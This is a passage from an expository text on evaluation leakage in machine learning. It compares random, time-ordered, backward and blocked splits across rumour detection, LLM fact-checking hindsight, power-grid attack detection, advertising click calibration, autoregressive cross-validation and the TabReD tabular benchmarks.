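PHEME allows a more direct check because it records the event each post is about. Mu and colleagues trained on all but one event and tested on the one left out, ignoring dates. Logistic regression scored 63.2 and BERT 70.7, close to their time-ordered scores of 63.9 and 73.7. On average, withholding an event lowered scores about as much as withholding later posts, though scores varied by five or six points from run to run.

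Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany found a much larger loss on a harder version of the task in *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection* (2021). They used PHEME's five largest events and three labels: true, false and unverified. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, had an F1 of 87.7 when they shuffled the posts. It scored 29.0 when they trained it on four events and tested it on the fifth, the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo. This was a single run on one event, so the size of the fall may not be typical.

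### Training on later posts and testing on earlier ones

If a dataset doesn't record which event each post is about, a researcher can split it backwards, training on the newest posts and testing on the oldest. Nobody would do this in practice, but it separates the events in the two sets just as a forward split does.

If the score falls equally in both directions, the model probably learned content specific to the events or dates in its training set, so it does badly on any other period. If the score falls in only one direction, chronological order may matter. For example, later posts may refer to earlier events, but not the other way round. But a forward test uses the newest posts and a backward test uses the oldest, so a one-way loss can also mean that one end of the dataset is unusually hard.

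Mu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*, compared all three splits. The Twitter datasets now had all four labels, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The others had two. Weibo 16 is the Weibo dataset from the earlier study, Weibo 20 is a newer one, and Sun-MM consists of tweets with pictures. BERT's accuracy from the text of the posts was:

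| Dataset | Random | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15 | 61.5% | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Twitter 16 | 59.8% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Weibo 16 | 91.8% | 88.9% | 80.9% |
| Weibo 20 | 92.0% | 73.8% | 89.8% |
| Sun-MM | 83.9% | 70.8% | 80.7% |

On Twitter 15 the two losses are almost identical, so they can be explained without assuming that rumours became harder to detect over time. Near-copies, words tied to one event and labels tied to particular dates would all produce this pattern, and a backward split can't distinguish between them.

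The Weibo datasets are less clear. Weibo 16 has the larger loss going backward, and Weibo 20 has it going forward. Mu and colleagues note that backward splits usually give higher accuracy than forward ones, and suggest that the models tend to learn recurrent rumours. That wouldn't explain Weibo 16. (They also write that backward splits beat random ones on Twitter 16, but their own scores show the reverse for every model.)

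They measured the overlap in vocabulary between training and test posts as the number of distinct words found in both, divided by the number found in either. On Twitter 15 this was 19.6% under a random split, 11.2% forward and 11.7% backward. Across all the datasets and splits, the correlation between overlap and accuracy was 0.865. Part of that correlation comes from comparing different datasets, because the Twitter posts have both the lowest overlap and four possible labels. Overlap also doesn't explain why accuracy sometimes dropped in only one time direction. In Weibo 20 it was 20.9% forward and 21.8% backward, but accuracy differed by 16 points.

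A further test removed the original post and gave the model only the comments. On Weibo 16, a network that reads comments had an accuracy of 92.9% under a random split, 93.8% forward and 73.0% backward. On Weibo 20, the figures were 92.5%, 85.1% and 94.4%. Accuracy still fell in one time direction on each dataset, so the wording of the original posts can't fully explain the losses.

Comments under false rumours often contained words such as "false" and "really?". A detector that reads them may be repeating what other users have already worked out. For a moderator who wants to catch a rumour in its first few minutes, those comments are leakage, and they are present under all three splits. The account that posted the message may also be a clue under every split. The non-rumours on Weibo came from mainstream news outlets, and a simple model given only user profile details probably learned to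 recognise them. It correctly classified 88.7% of Weibo 16 posts under a random split and 93.6% under a forward one.

### Predicting the label from a tweet's ID

Pelrine and colleagues used tweet IDs to test directly whether dates give away the labels. Twitter builds each ID from the time of posting. For the 18-digit IDs of the mid-2010s, the first two digits place a tweet within about four weeks and the first three within about three days. These digits contain no information about what a tweet says or who wrote it.

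Pelrine and colleagues trained a random forest on the digits alone. Twitter 15 has four labels, so guessing gives an F1 of about 25. The forest scored 72.1 with two digits and 80.1 with three, while the best published method, which used the text, scored 91.0. Non-rumours were the easiest to identify, with an F1 above 98. On Twitter 16, the forest came close to the best published method.

A real detector doesn't usually receive the ID, but it can infer the date from the words. Twitter 15 has 28 posts that contain "Clinton" and 44 that contain "Trump", all labelled either "unverified" or "non-rumour". In Twitter 16, the word "Steve" almost guarantees the label "false", because the dataset includes 17 copies or near-copies of one post about the adoption of Steve Jobs.

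Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, applied the test to more datasets. They trained a random forest to separate true from false items using only the first three digits of the tweet ID, or the date itself where a dataset had one. The problem was again most severe in Twitter 15 and Twitter 16, where time alone gave F1 scores above 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Three collections of longer news articles (BanFakeNews, ISOT Fake News and TI-CNN) also had strong links between date and label, and MediaEval and Rumors had weaker ones. On most of the other datasets they could test, the random forest did little better than guessing, but only a small fraction of all the datasets came with dates.

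A dataset can pass the test and still contain other spurious relations. CoAID, a collection about COVID-19, passed, yet Thibault and colleagues could predict its labels unrealistically well from the 40 most common words.

A classifier can score well on a random split by using dates, because the split preserves the link between date and label. If nearly all the posts from one week in March are false, then nearly all the training and test posts from that week will be false too. The classifier can label most of those test posts correctly just by recognising the week, much as a model in the three-year digit example could recognise the year from the background tint.

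Under a time-ordered split, every test post is later than every training post. A random forest given only the ID digits treats all the test posts like the latest training posts, so its predictions are of little use. A text classifier also does worse because it no longer recognises the events. But its score would fall in much the same way if the labels had never depended on the date and people had started spreading new kinds of rumour, so the lower score alone does not identify the cause. The ID test isolates the labels' dependence on the date.

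The ID test is also limited, because it shows only that a classifier could use dates, not that a particular text classifier does. To help settle this, Pelrine and colleagues propose replacing the true posts with others from about the same dates as the false ones, though they left this to future work. If a classifier's random-split score then fell sharply, the dates would be the likely reason. This approach resembles replacing the software codes in the hospital records.

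Another approach is to use a model that hasn't trained on the dataset and so can't have learned its link between dates and labels. Thibault and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge the posts directly. Its F1 was 66.5% on Twitter 15 and 55.8% on Twitter 16, well below what the dates alone achieve. Some of that shortfall comes from the datasets, since reviewers judged many sampled claims too vague for anyone to check. The labels can also be too crude. Reviewers examined 100 GPT-4 answers that disagreed with the labels of another dataset, LIAR-New, and found the reasoning valid in 55.

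### A smaller gap in newspaper comments

In *No Time Like the Present*, Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) studied a dataset with a much weaker connection between date and label. A large German newspaper gave them 256,173 reader comments from November 2018 to June 2020, including the 16,850 that its moderators had rejected. Accepted and rejected comments came from the same site over the same months, so a classifier couldn't separate them by recognising different collection periods.

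They trained one classifier on comments from before November 2019 and another on an equally large sample from the whole period, and tested both on the same later comments. Only the dates of the training comments differed. Most comparisons of random and time-ordered splits also change the test set, which makes the gap in results harder to interpret.

The classifier trained on the whole period had an F1 of 0.632, and the one trained on earlier comments had 0.590. This gap of about four points is far smaller than BERT's 35-point gap on Twitter 15. The tasks differ in other ways, but one would expect this contrast if much of the Twitter gap came from how researchers collected the posts.

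The gap also varied by month. It was one point in January 2020 (0.651 against 0.641) and nearly twelve in March (0.642 against 0.525), when the pandemic dominated the news. "Corona" appeared 123 times in the comments from January and February and 3,019 times in those from March and April. Justen and colleagues think that the topics and targets of abuse changed more than the moderators' standards did, which would make this mainly covariate shift, but they didn't test the two separately.

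Justen and colleagues also divided the data into five four-month periods, took 5,007 comments from each, and tested a classifier from every period on all the others. F1 fell by as much as 0.31 when classifiers were tested on later periods, but little or not at all when they were tested on earlier ones. They suggest that this difference arises because later comments still mention older stories, so the training data for later classifiers include the old vocabulary as well as the new.

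This is hard to confirm because the final period, March to June 2020, falls within the pandemic and can serve as a test period only in the forward direction. Even the classifier trained on comments from the whole timeline did worse as the pandemic went on, falling to 0.572 in June. So the one-way loss may come largely from one exceptional event at the end of the data. Repeating the comparison without that period would be an easy check.

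### Language models that already know the outcome

A large language model is trained on so much text that the data may include how a story ended, even before anyone trains the model to detect misinformation. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested this with claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, most of them from 2020. They asked Qwen3-14B, whose training data extended past that year, to judge 2,554 claims without any evidence. Then they replaced dates and the names of people, places and organisations with neutral placeholders and asked again.

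Removing the names barely changed accuracy, which fell from 71.0% to 67.8%. But the share of true claims that the model classified as true fell from 42% to 13%, while the share of false claims it classified as false rose from 85% to 94%. Most of the claims were false, so the two changes nearly cancelled out in overall accuracy. For the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020, removing the names switched the model's prediction from certainly true to certainly false.

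Hiding names makes a claim harder to judge even for a model with no memory of the outcome. Lu and Setiawan therefore repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, whose training text ended in 2017, and found that it accepted more true claims after the names were hidden. They conclude that most of Qwen's loss came from memory. GPT-2-XL is a weak comparison, though, because it was right on only 60.6% of the original claims, while calling every claim false would have been right on 67.9%. A more capable model with equally old training data might have made good use of the names without knowing the outcome.

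Search results are a second source of hindsight. When Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen only evidence that they could date to before the claim, it was right 78.2% of the time. With all the evidence in the dataset, it was right 84.4% of the time, a gain of 6.3 points before rounding. But they had found no earlier evidence for 54% of the claims, so for those the comparison was between some evidence and none. For the remaining claims, the gain was 3.1 points. They treat this as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because some of the evidence they left out was undated and may have come before the claim. On a second dataset, QuanTemp++, where only about 4% of the evidence was later than the claim, there was almost no gain.

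The correct verdict can depend on the date. In April 2020 Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 had been made in a laboratory, and in May 2021 it began to allow them. Lu and Setiawan argue that a fact-checker should be judged on the information available when the claim appeared.

Another option is to keep collecting new claims. *LiveFact* (2026) reports that results on claims collected in December 2025 agreed closely with those from November, and that Qwen3-235B scored highest in both months, averaging 71.02% in December. One month is too short to reveal a slow decline. Leading models also often labelled a claim ambiguous when the evidence they were given was enough to show that it was false, an error with no obvious connection to dates.

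## Power-grid attacks and advertising clicks: leakage, change and the choice of cut-off date

Near-copies explained only a few points of the large score gap in the rumour datasets. Near-copies are much more common in data that a machine records continuously, such as share prices or network traffic, because each record resembles the one before it. A 2026 preprint on power-grid attacks tries to measure how much of a score gap comes from near-copies and how much from change over time. Another, on advertising clicks, shows how much the size of the gap can depend on the cut-off date.

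### Overlapping windows in financial data

A model that forecasts a share price usually takes a window of recent days as its input. Daniel (2019), in *Financial Time Series Data Processing for Machine Learning*, uses windows of 20 daily returns, where a return is the proportional change in price from one day to the next. The first window covers days 0 to 19, and the model predicts the return on day 20. The next covers days 1 to 20, and the model predicts the return on day 21, so the two windows share 19 of their 20 returns. If a developer shuffles these windows before splitting them into training and test sets, nearly every test window will have a close neighbour in the training set.

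How much this inflates the score depends on the label. Suppose daily returns are independent of one another, so nobody can forecast them. If the label is the next day's return, the neighbouring window's label is a different day's return, so copying it doesn't help.

Now suppose the label is whether the price will be higher in 20 days, which is one of the labels Daniel uses. The labels of neighbouring windows then cover periods with 19 of their 20 days in common. If returns follow a bell curve centred on zero, these labels agree about 90% of the time (1/2 + arcsin(0.95)/π). A model that found the training window with the most days in common and copied its label would be right about 90% of the time in a shuffled test, and 50% of the time on later data. This imaginary market never changes, so the whole 40-point gap comes from leakage.

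For comparison, Daniel trained a neural network with this label on the daily prices of a large American share fund. The network predicted a rise every time, so it was right for the 69% of validation windows in which the price rose.

Daniel recommends splitting the windows in time order first, then shuffling only the training part. With a 20-day label, the developer should also drop the last 20 training windows, because their labels depend on prices not yet known on the cut-off date.

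### Separating leakage from change on a power grid

Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, tested models that detect attacks on a power grid from electrical measurements and network traffic. Their main dataset contains recordings of normal operation and of five kinds of attack, including ransomware and the injection of false meter readings. They cut the recordings into half-second windows and kept the 1,529 that had both electrical and traffic data. Each window has 34 features, such as the average voltage and the number of data packets, which the models use to assign it to one of the six classes. The scores below are macro-F1.

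Successive windows come from the same recording, half a second apart, so they usually look alike and always have the same label. In shuffled five-fold cross-validation, about 96% of test windows have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set.

Hoque and colleagues removed most of these near-copies with time-blocked cross-validation, in which each fold is a continuous stretch of time. The model trains on all the other stretches, including later ones, so only the windows at the edges of a test stretch have an immediate neighbour in the training set. They also ran a time-ordered test, training on the first 75% of each class's windows and testing on the last 25%.

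The blocked split removes the near-copies but keeps later data in training, so the drop from the shuffled score to the blocked score estimates leakage. The further drop from the blocked score to the time-ordered score estimates the effect of change, because the model no longer has any training data from the later period.

| Model | Shuffled | Time-blocked | Average over eight cut-off dates | Last 25% of each recording |
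|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.95 | – | 0.89 | – |
| Neural network, one window | 0.91 | – | 0.86 | – |
| Neural network, five windows | 0.99 | – | 0.87 | – |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | – | 0.79 | – |
| Graph network | 0.83 | – | – | 0.70 |

For the random forest, leakage would account for 0.03 of the 0.16 gap and change for the other 0.13. Hoque and colleagues conclude that change over time is the main cause of the lower score.

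I would be wrong to treat the 0.03 as exact, though.

Scores on the blocked folds vary by 0.06 around their average. One of these folds holds out the end of the timeline, so it is itself a time-ordered test. The preprint gives no scores for individual folds, but four folds at 0.96 and a final one at 0.81 would produce an average of 0.93 and a spread of 0.06. In that case there would be almost no leakage from neighbouring windows, and the 0.03 difference would be another effect of change over time.

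The other models have no blocked score, so nobody can divide their gaps in this way. This matters most for the neural network that reads five windows at a time (the current one and the four before it), which had the highest shuffled score and the largest fall, 0.12. Hoque and colleagues suggest in one place that such a model is more exposed to change, and in another that shuffling let it train on near-copies of test inputs. The second explanation is plausible because successive inputs to this network share four of their five windows, much like the overlapping windows of daily returns. A blocked score would help decide between the two explanations.

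### Eight cut-off dates and a single one

The 0.80 comes from a single cut-off, so it depends on what happened in the last quarter of each recording. Hoque and colleagues therefore repeated the time-ordered test with eight successive cut-off times, placed between 50% and 85% of the way through each recording, which lasts only minutes. Each time, they trained on everything before the cut-off and tested on the next 15%. The random forest averaged 0.88, plus or minus 0.06, with scores ranging from 0.77 to 0.97.

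Forecasters call this procedure rolling-origin evaluation. The training set can grow with each new cut-off date, as it did here, or keep a fixed length and slide forward. *lassopack* (2019), a paper on statistical software, illustrates both versions. With a sliding window, the amount of training data can't explain a difference in results between two cut-off dates.

At the most favourable cut-off, the forest scored 0.97, slightly above its shuffled score, so a researcher who had tried only that cut-off would have reported no score gap. The choice of cut-off also affects the estimate of change. Measured from the blocked score of 0.93, the loss is 0.13 with the single split but 0.05 with the average of the eight splits, which is not much more than the 0.03 attributed to leakage.

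Hoque and colleagues prefer 0.88 as their main figure and treat 0.80 as a pessimistic case. But the scores tended to fall as the cut-off moved later and the training set grew, so a shortage of training data can't explain the fall. If the decline continued, the next few minutes would resemble the end of the recording more than its middle, and 0.80 would be the better forecast. An average over many cut-off dates is a good summary of scores that vary without a trend, but the order of the scores matters more when there is one.

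The eight scores also contain less information than eight separate tests would, because with evenly spaced cut-offs each test stretch shares two-thirds of its windows with the next. The windows for each class add up to only two or three minutes, so "change over time" here means how an attack or its background traffic developed during one recording, and the experiment can't show how well a detector would detect next year's attacks.

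A more serious problem affects every column of the table. Each class comes from its own recording, so a model can tell the classes apart by recognising the recording. The two most influential features, the number of packets and their total length, could each reflect how busy the network was that day as easily as what the attacker was doing. All the splits preserve this relation, because each one trains and tests on parts of the same six recordings. Hoque and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound, and say that confirming them would require data in which several classes share one recording. The Android detectors had a similar fault when their harmless and malicious apps came from different markets.

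Ecologists have described the same combination of problems. Roberts et al. (2017) warn that random cross-validation seriously underestimates error when observations are related in time or space. They worry even more that such data give a model ample opportunity to overfit using predictors that have no causal link to the outcome.

### Clicks on advertisements at two cut-off dates

The click-prediction study, *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, has far more data than the power-grid study but covers only ten days. Its log records 40.4 million displays of advertisements from 21 to 30 October 2014, of which 17% led to a click. The study compares logistic regression with two neural networks, DeepFM and DCN-v2.

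For the first cut-off date, the models were trained on 21–25 October and tested on each of the next four days. For the second, the training and test periods both moved one day later. The random split mixed all ten days. The table compares the random split with the first test day after each cut-off date.

| Model | AUC: random | AUC: first cut-off | AUC: second cut-off | Calibration error: random | Calibration error: first cut-off | Calibration error: second cut-off |
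|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.7455 | 0.7320 | 0.7457 | 0.0051 | 0.0092 | 0.0097 |
| DeepFM | 0.7570 | 0.7431 | 0.7562 | 0.0038 | 0.0069 | 0.0040 |
| DCN-v2 | 0.7549 | 0.7408 | 0.7558 | 0.0051 | 0.0070 | 0.0044 |

At the first cut-off date, the random split raised AUC by about 0.014 for all three models. At the second, the difference was less than 0.001 in either direction.

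The amount of training data may explain part of the first gap. The random split had 4.00 million training examples, compared with 3.34 million for the first cut-off date and 3.95 million for the second. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a gap of between 0.009 and 0.019 returned on the third and fourth days after the second cut-off date.

AUC seems to depend heavily on the test day. The study tested models from both cut-off dates on the whole of Tuesday 28 October and Wednesday 29 October. The later cut-off date raised AUC on a given day by between 0.001 and 0.005. AUC was between 0.013 and 0.015 lower on Wednesday than on Tuesday, a difference as large as the score gap at the first cut-off date. Wednesday's greater distance from the training data does not alone explain this drop, because for the models trained up to 25 October, Tuesday was the third day after the cut-off date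 and had the highest AUC of the four days.

A random split averages over easy and hard days, while a time-ordered test may fall on either. The difference between the two scores therefore reflects both the effect of training on later data and how hard the test day happened to be. Testing both models on the same day would remove the second effect, as Justen and colleagues did when they tested two classifiers on the same later newspaper comments.

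### Calibration and ranking respond differently

Calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) matters in advertising because a bidding system sets its bids by multiplying the predicted chance of a click by the value of a click. If a model doubled every probability, the system would bid twice as much.

The study measures calibration error by sorting the predictions into 15 bands of equal width. It takes the absolute difference between the average prediction and the actual click rate in each band, then averages these differences, giving more weight to bands with more predictions. For example, a band with an average prediction of 20% and a click rate of 15% has a difference of 0.05.

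For logistic regression, the random split gave a calibration error of 0.0051, about half the error on the first test day after either cut-off date. At the second cut-off date there was no gap in AUC, so a developer who compared only AUC would have missed the difference in calibration. The two neural networks' calibration errors varied so much between training runs with different random starting points that the researcher drew no conclusion about the size of their gap on the first test day. Over all the models and test days, though, the random split gave the lower calibration error in 20 to 23 of 24 comparisons, depending on the starting point.

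Calibration did not get steadily worse as the training data aged. After the first cut-off date, the average error of logistic regression on the four test days was 0.0091, 0.0116, 0.0082 and 0.0057. After the second, it was 0.0095, 0.0099, 0.0073 and 0.0107. In the main run from the first cut-off date, all three models predicted too few clicks on the Sunday and Monday and too many on the Wednesday, so a correction based on the Wednesday alone would have moved the Sunday predictions in the wrong direction.

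These errors had little practical effect in a simulated auction, where correcting the probabilities with recent data changed profit by between −0.21% and +0.26%. The auction used invented market prices, so real profits might respond differently, and other systems that use the probabilities directly might be more sensitive to the errors.

### Conclusions that rest on one date

The attempt to correct the probabilities shows how a finding from one cut-off date can fail at the next. The study adjusted each model's output using the six hours of clicks before each test period, which made calibration worse in about a third of cases. At the first cut-off date, in the main run, the harm was concentrated on the fourth test day, and the rule "the correction does harm on the fourth day" was right in 92% of cases. At the second cut-off date, the same rule was right in 58% of cases, while assuming that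 the correction never did harm would have been right in 67%. The better of the two correction methods also differed between the two dates.

A large test set doesn't protect against this. Each test day had between 2.6 and 5.3 million displays, so resampling them gave very narrow error bars, and 43 of the 48 changes in calibration error appeared statistically significant. Yet 20 of those 43 were within the variation caused by the random starting point alone. The error bars only show how a result might vary across displays from the same day with the same trained model, so they give no information about other days.

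In the study, corrections fitted to the previous 12 hours worked much better than corrections fitted to the previous hour. The researcher then took a random 5% of the 12-hour data, which left as many displays as in the single hour, and the correction kept 88% of its advantage. Most of the benefit therefore came from covering more hours rather than from having more examples. The same reasoning applies to testing, where even three million clicks and non-clicks from one Sunday represent only that day.

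Two cut-off dates are better than one, but these two share four of their five training days and three of their four test days. The study describes them as two views of one ten-day span. Each cut-off date needs nine days of data, so the study could not have used separate spans. A longer log would allow test periods that don't overlap, and the differences between them would better indicate how much the next period might differ. For now, the findings of a 0.014 gap and of no gap are both accurate, but they describe particular days in October 2014.

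### When shuffling a time series is valid

Shuffling is sound for one common kind of forecasting model. An autoregressive model predicts the next value of a series from its own earlier values, as when someone forecasts tomorrow's temperature from the temperatures of the past week. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, argue that ordinary k-fold cross-validation is valid for such models under certain conditions:

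1. The model is purely autoregressive, so its only inputs are earlier values of the series it predicts.
2. Its errors are uncorrelated, so a forecast that is too high today gives no hint about tomorrow's error.
3. The series is stationary, which means that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time.

To see why the errors matter, write each value as μ + ε. Here μ is the best possible prediction from the past and ε is the part that nobody could have predicted. Let m be the prediction of a model fitted without that value. The squared error on the held-out value is then:

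(μ + ε − m)² = ε² + (μ − m)² + 2με − 2mε

The average of ε² is the same for every model, and the average of 2με is zero because the past contains no information about ε. If 2mε also averages zero, the held-out error is the unavoidable noise plus the model's distance from the best prediction, so the model with the lowest cross-validation error is the one closest to that prediction.

The term 2mε distorts the measured error when errors are correlated. Suppose a model leaves out an important earlier value, so that its errors come in runs of the same sign. After shuffling, the days on either side of a test day are in the training set, and a flexible model fits their errors too. Its prediction for the test day then leans in the same direction as that day's own error. The product mε is therefore positive on average, and subtracting 2mε makes the measured error too low. If the errors are uncorrelated,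 the neighbouring days' errors don't help predict the test day's error.

A model with too many inputs is more likely to meet the condition on errors than one with too few. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) explains that an overfitted model leaves no correlation in its errors, while an underfitted one may leave some, and cross-validation then underestimates the true error. Cross-validation can therefore detect overfitting, but its results may be misleading when a model is too simple. A developer can check the condition by measuring whether each error is correlated with earlier ones. The R-bloggers software announcement *cross validation for time series* (2016) omits this condition and recommends the method for any model whose predictors are earlier values of the series.

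When the conditions hold, shuffling has an advantage because every part of the series serves as test data in turn. Bergmeir and colleagues found, in a simulation study and a real example, that k-fold cross-validation compared well with testing on the end of the series and with methods designed for time series.

Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, objects that unpredictable errors are not quite enough. In the simplest autoregressive model, each value is a fixed multiple ρ of the previous one plus an error. A held-out day's value, including its error, stays in the training set as the input for the next day. The estimate of ρ therefore depends on the held-out error, and the average of mε need not be zero. The last day is an exception because no later day uses it as an input. When it is held out, the training data are all earlier, as in a time-ordered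 split.

The size of this bias can differ between models, so it could change which model ranks first. But Lusompa also notes that the bias disappears as the series gets longer, and does not measure its size in a series of ordinary length. The bias is a good reason to distrust small differences between models fitted to short series, but a much weaker reason to avoid shuffling a long one.

When errors are correlated, one remedy is to leave a gap around each test point. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) describes a version in which the developer tests on one observation at a time and removes a fixed number of observations on either side from the training set. This reduces the correlation between training and test data, but the model still trains on observations from after the test point, so the test doesn't show how much worse the model performs when the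 data change over time.

The forecast of the next day's return comes closest to meeting the conditions, provided that the model uses only past returns. The 95% overlap between windows is then not in itself a reason to avoid shuffling. With the 20-day label, the errors are correlated because neighbouring outcomes share 19 days. Stationarity is also doubtful over decades of share prices. Daniel's returns passed a standard test that rules out a random walk, one kind of non-stationarity, but the test isn't designed to detect an increase in volatility.

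The power-grid detector meets none of the three conditions. It identifies an attack from current measurements instead of forecasting a series from its own past. Its errors probably cluster in time, since a window that looks like ransomware is likely to be followed by another. Its falling scores suggest that the later parts of the recordings differ from the earlier ones.

The click models predict from the website, the device and the placement of the advertisement, so they aren't autoregressive either. Their errors are also correlated within a day, as on the Monday when all three models trained up to 25 October predicted too few clicks. A shuffled test puts other displays from that Monday into the training set, so the model can learn how that day differed from others.

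## Industrial tables: how the split affects the choice of model

A developer who only needs to choose between models can tolerate inflated scores if every model's score is inflated by about the same amount. This was nearly the case for MNIST, where the ranking of classifiers hardly changed on the recovered digits. On the dated tables that companies use to predict loan defaults or delivery times, however, the ranking depends on whether the split is random or time-ordered. The developer also has to hold out data twice, once to choose a model and once to score the chosen model. Two studies of the same eight tables seem at first to disagree about whether shuffling is acceptable.

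### Eight tables with dates

In a table of this kind, each row is a case, such as a loan, and each column is a feature. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 tables that researchers often use to compare models, and found leaks in eleven. For example, a random split of a bicycle-hire record lets a model predict demand at one moment from training rows just before and after it. Among the tables without leaks, 53 contained data that could have changed over the period covered, but only 15 included the dates needed for a time-ordered split.

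The researchers therefore built a benchmark, TabReD, from eight tables with dates. Four come from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, and four from systems in use at a large technology company. Three of the tasks are to predict whether a customer will buy home insurance, redeem a discount or default on a loan. The other five are to predict the price of a home in Moscow, a restaurant's cooking time, a grocery delivery time, a driving time and the temperature. Models are trained on the oldest rows, validated on later ones and tested on the newest.

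The comparison is mostly between decision trees, neural networks and retrieval-based models. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a flat is larger than 60 square metres. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost each add up the predictions of many small trees, with every new tree correcting the errors of those before it. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a plain neural network that passes the features through layers of weighted sums. A version called MLP-PLR first expands each numerical feature into a longer list of learned values. Retrieval-based models such as TabR and ModernNCA use the labels of the training rows most similar to a new case, much like the nearest-neighbour rule but with a learned measure of similarity.

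On the newest rows, XGBoost had an average rank of 2.9 across the eight tables, MLP-PLR 3.8, the plain MLP 5.0, ModernNCA 5.6 and TabR 6.0. The last two are retrieval-based models, and they did poorly here despite having beaten strong tree ensembles on older benchmarks, where random splits are the norm. The split may not be the reason, because the TabReD tables also have far more features, many of them correlated or uninformative. Rubachev and colleagues suspect that both differences matter.

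### The same tables under both splits

To isolate the effect of the split, Rubachev and colleagues tested XGBoost, MLP, MLP-PLR and TabR on the same tables under three time-ordered splits and three random ones. They slid a window along the data to give each time-ordered split different cut-off dates. The training, validation and test sets were the same size in both kinds of split, so the amount of training data can't explain differences in results between them. They trained every model from 15 random starting points on each split and averaged the results.

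Scores were generally worse and more variable on later data, especially for home prices, deliveries and discounts. More importantly, the differences between models changed. XGBoost's lead over the neural networks was smaller under the time-ordered splits on six of the eight tables, so a developer who relied on a random split would have overestimated the benefit of choosing it. TabR beat the plain MLP on cooking times and insurance, and even XGBoost on temperature, but presumably under the random splits, because it has no clear lead over those rivals in the main time-ordered results.

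### Leakage or difficulty with change

Rubachev and colleagues suggest that tree ensembles may do better on random splits because they exploit time-based leakage. To do so, the ensembles would have to infer the date from other features, as the digit and rumour classifiers could. This is easy with the Moscow table, which includes national economic indicators at the time of each sale. If an indicator has one value per month, a tree can use it to identify the month and then learn that month's prices.

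There is better evidence of this for retrieval-based models, though it comes from another table. That table records the same Facebook material at several points in time, and the task is to predict how many comments will follow. A random split therefore puts closely related rows in both the training and test sets. TabR exploited this leak and improved greatly. Rubachev and colleagues have no equivalent evidence for XGBoost on their tables.

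XGBoost's lead could also shrink because trees are bad at continuing a trend. When an indicator moves outside its range in the training data, a tree makes the same prediction as it would at the edge of that range. If Moscow prices kept rising after the cut-off date, XGBoost would fall behind a network that had learned a steady relation between the indicator and the price, even if leakage had not inflated XGBoost's random-split score.

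A blocked split, like the one Hoque and colleagues used on their power-grid recordings, would help to separate these explanations. If a developer held out whole months from the middle of the Moscow table, XGBoost would train on rows from before and after each held-out month, but none from the month itself. If its lead shrank there too, leakage would be the more likely cause. If its lead shrank only on the newest rows, the cause would more likely be the trees' difficulty with change. The leakage explanation is plausible but untested.

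### Shuffling only the data before the cut-off date

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, used the same eight tables and always tested on the newest rows. They changed only how they divided the earlier rows into training and validation sets. TabReD validates on the last stretch before the test period. Cai and Ye instead shuffled everything from before the test period and drew the validation set at random, which looks like a step backwards. Yet results on the later test data improved by 2.17%, averaged over eleven methods. (This percentage combines the rise in AUC on yes-or-no tasks with the fall in typical error on numerical ones.)

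The validation set guides the choice of settings and determines when a neural network stops training, but the model doesn't train on the rows in that set. In TabReD, these are the newest rows before the test period, which are probably the ones most like the test data.

Cai and Ye separated these effects with four further splits, (a) to (d), all with the same test set. On each split they ran MLP-PLR, ModernNCA and TabM, a method that trains a group of closely linked networks and averages their predictions. The last column is the average of the three methods' improvements over split (c).

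| Split | Training rows | Validation rows | Gain over (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (c) | Older | Close in time to the training rows | – |
| (a) | Same as (c) | Further from the training rows | 0.59% |
| (b) | Newer | Same as (a) | 2.21% |
| (d) | Newer | Older than the training rows | 1.30% |

In split (c), the validation rows are close in time to the training rows, but the test rows are much later. Validation therefore measures how well a model performs after a short delay, although the test involves a long one. Cai and Ye call this mismatch validation bias. Split (a) reduces it by moving the validation set further from the training rows, and this change alone improves the results by 0.59%.

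Split (b) keeps the validation and test sets of (a) but trains on newer rows, which improves performance by 1.62%. ModernNCA improves most, by 2.19%. This makes sense because it predicts from the labels of past cases, which can become outdated, as house prices do.

A developer can't use the same rows for both training and validation, so if she trains on the newest rows, she has to validate on others. Split (d) validates on older rows. It does 0.91% worse than (b) but still better than (a), so the gain from training on newer rows is larger than the loss from validating on older ones.

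Two tables produce almost all of this average gain. Based on the individual scores, the Moscow housing table accounts for about three-quarters of the 1.62%, and the discount table for nearly all the rest. On the other six tables, newer training rows improved results by only about 0.03% on average. ModernNCA's error on house prices fell by 14%, from 0.284 to 0.243, while its error on driving times rose slightly. Rows in the housing and discount tables are also the most unevenly spread over time. Cai and Ye kept the number of rows equal across splits, but not the length of time, so the same change of split may cover a very different period in those two tables.

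Rubachev and colleagues had already tried to favour recent data by refitting the last layer of an MLP on the newest fifth of its training rows, but this gave no overall benefit. Those rows all came from before the validation period, so the network still had no training data from just before the test.

### The instability of random validation

With random validation, the result depends partly on which rows land in the validation set. The standard deviation of the test scores was 154% higher on average than with TabReD's split. This comparison is slightly unfair, because TabReD's split is fixed, while the figure for random validation includes differences between three shuffles as well as between 15 starting points. Still, a developer who shuffles once cannot tell whether she got a good shuffle. The average increase is large partly because tree ensembles varied so little with TabReD's split.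 On the discount table, XGBoost's standard deviation rose from 0.0005 to 0.0024, but its AUC also rose from 0.576 to 0.620.

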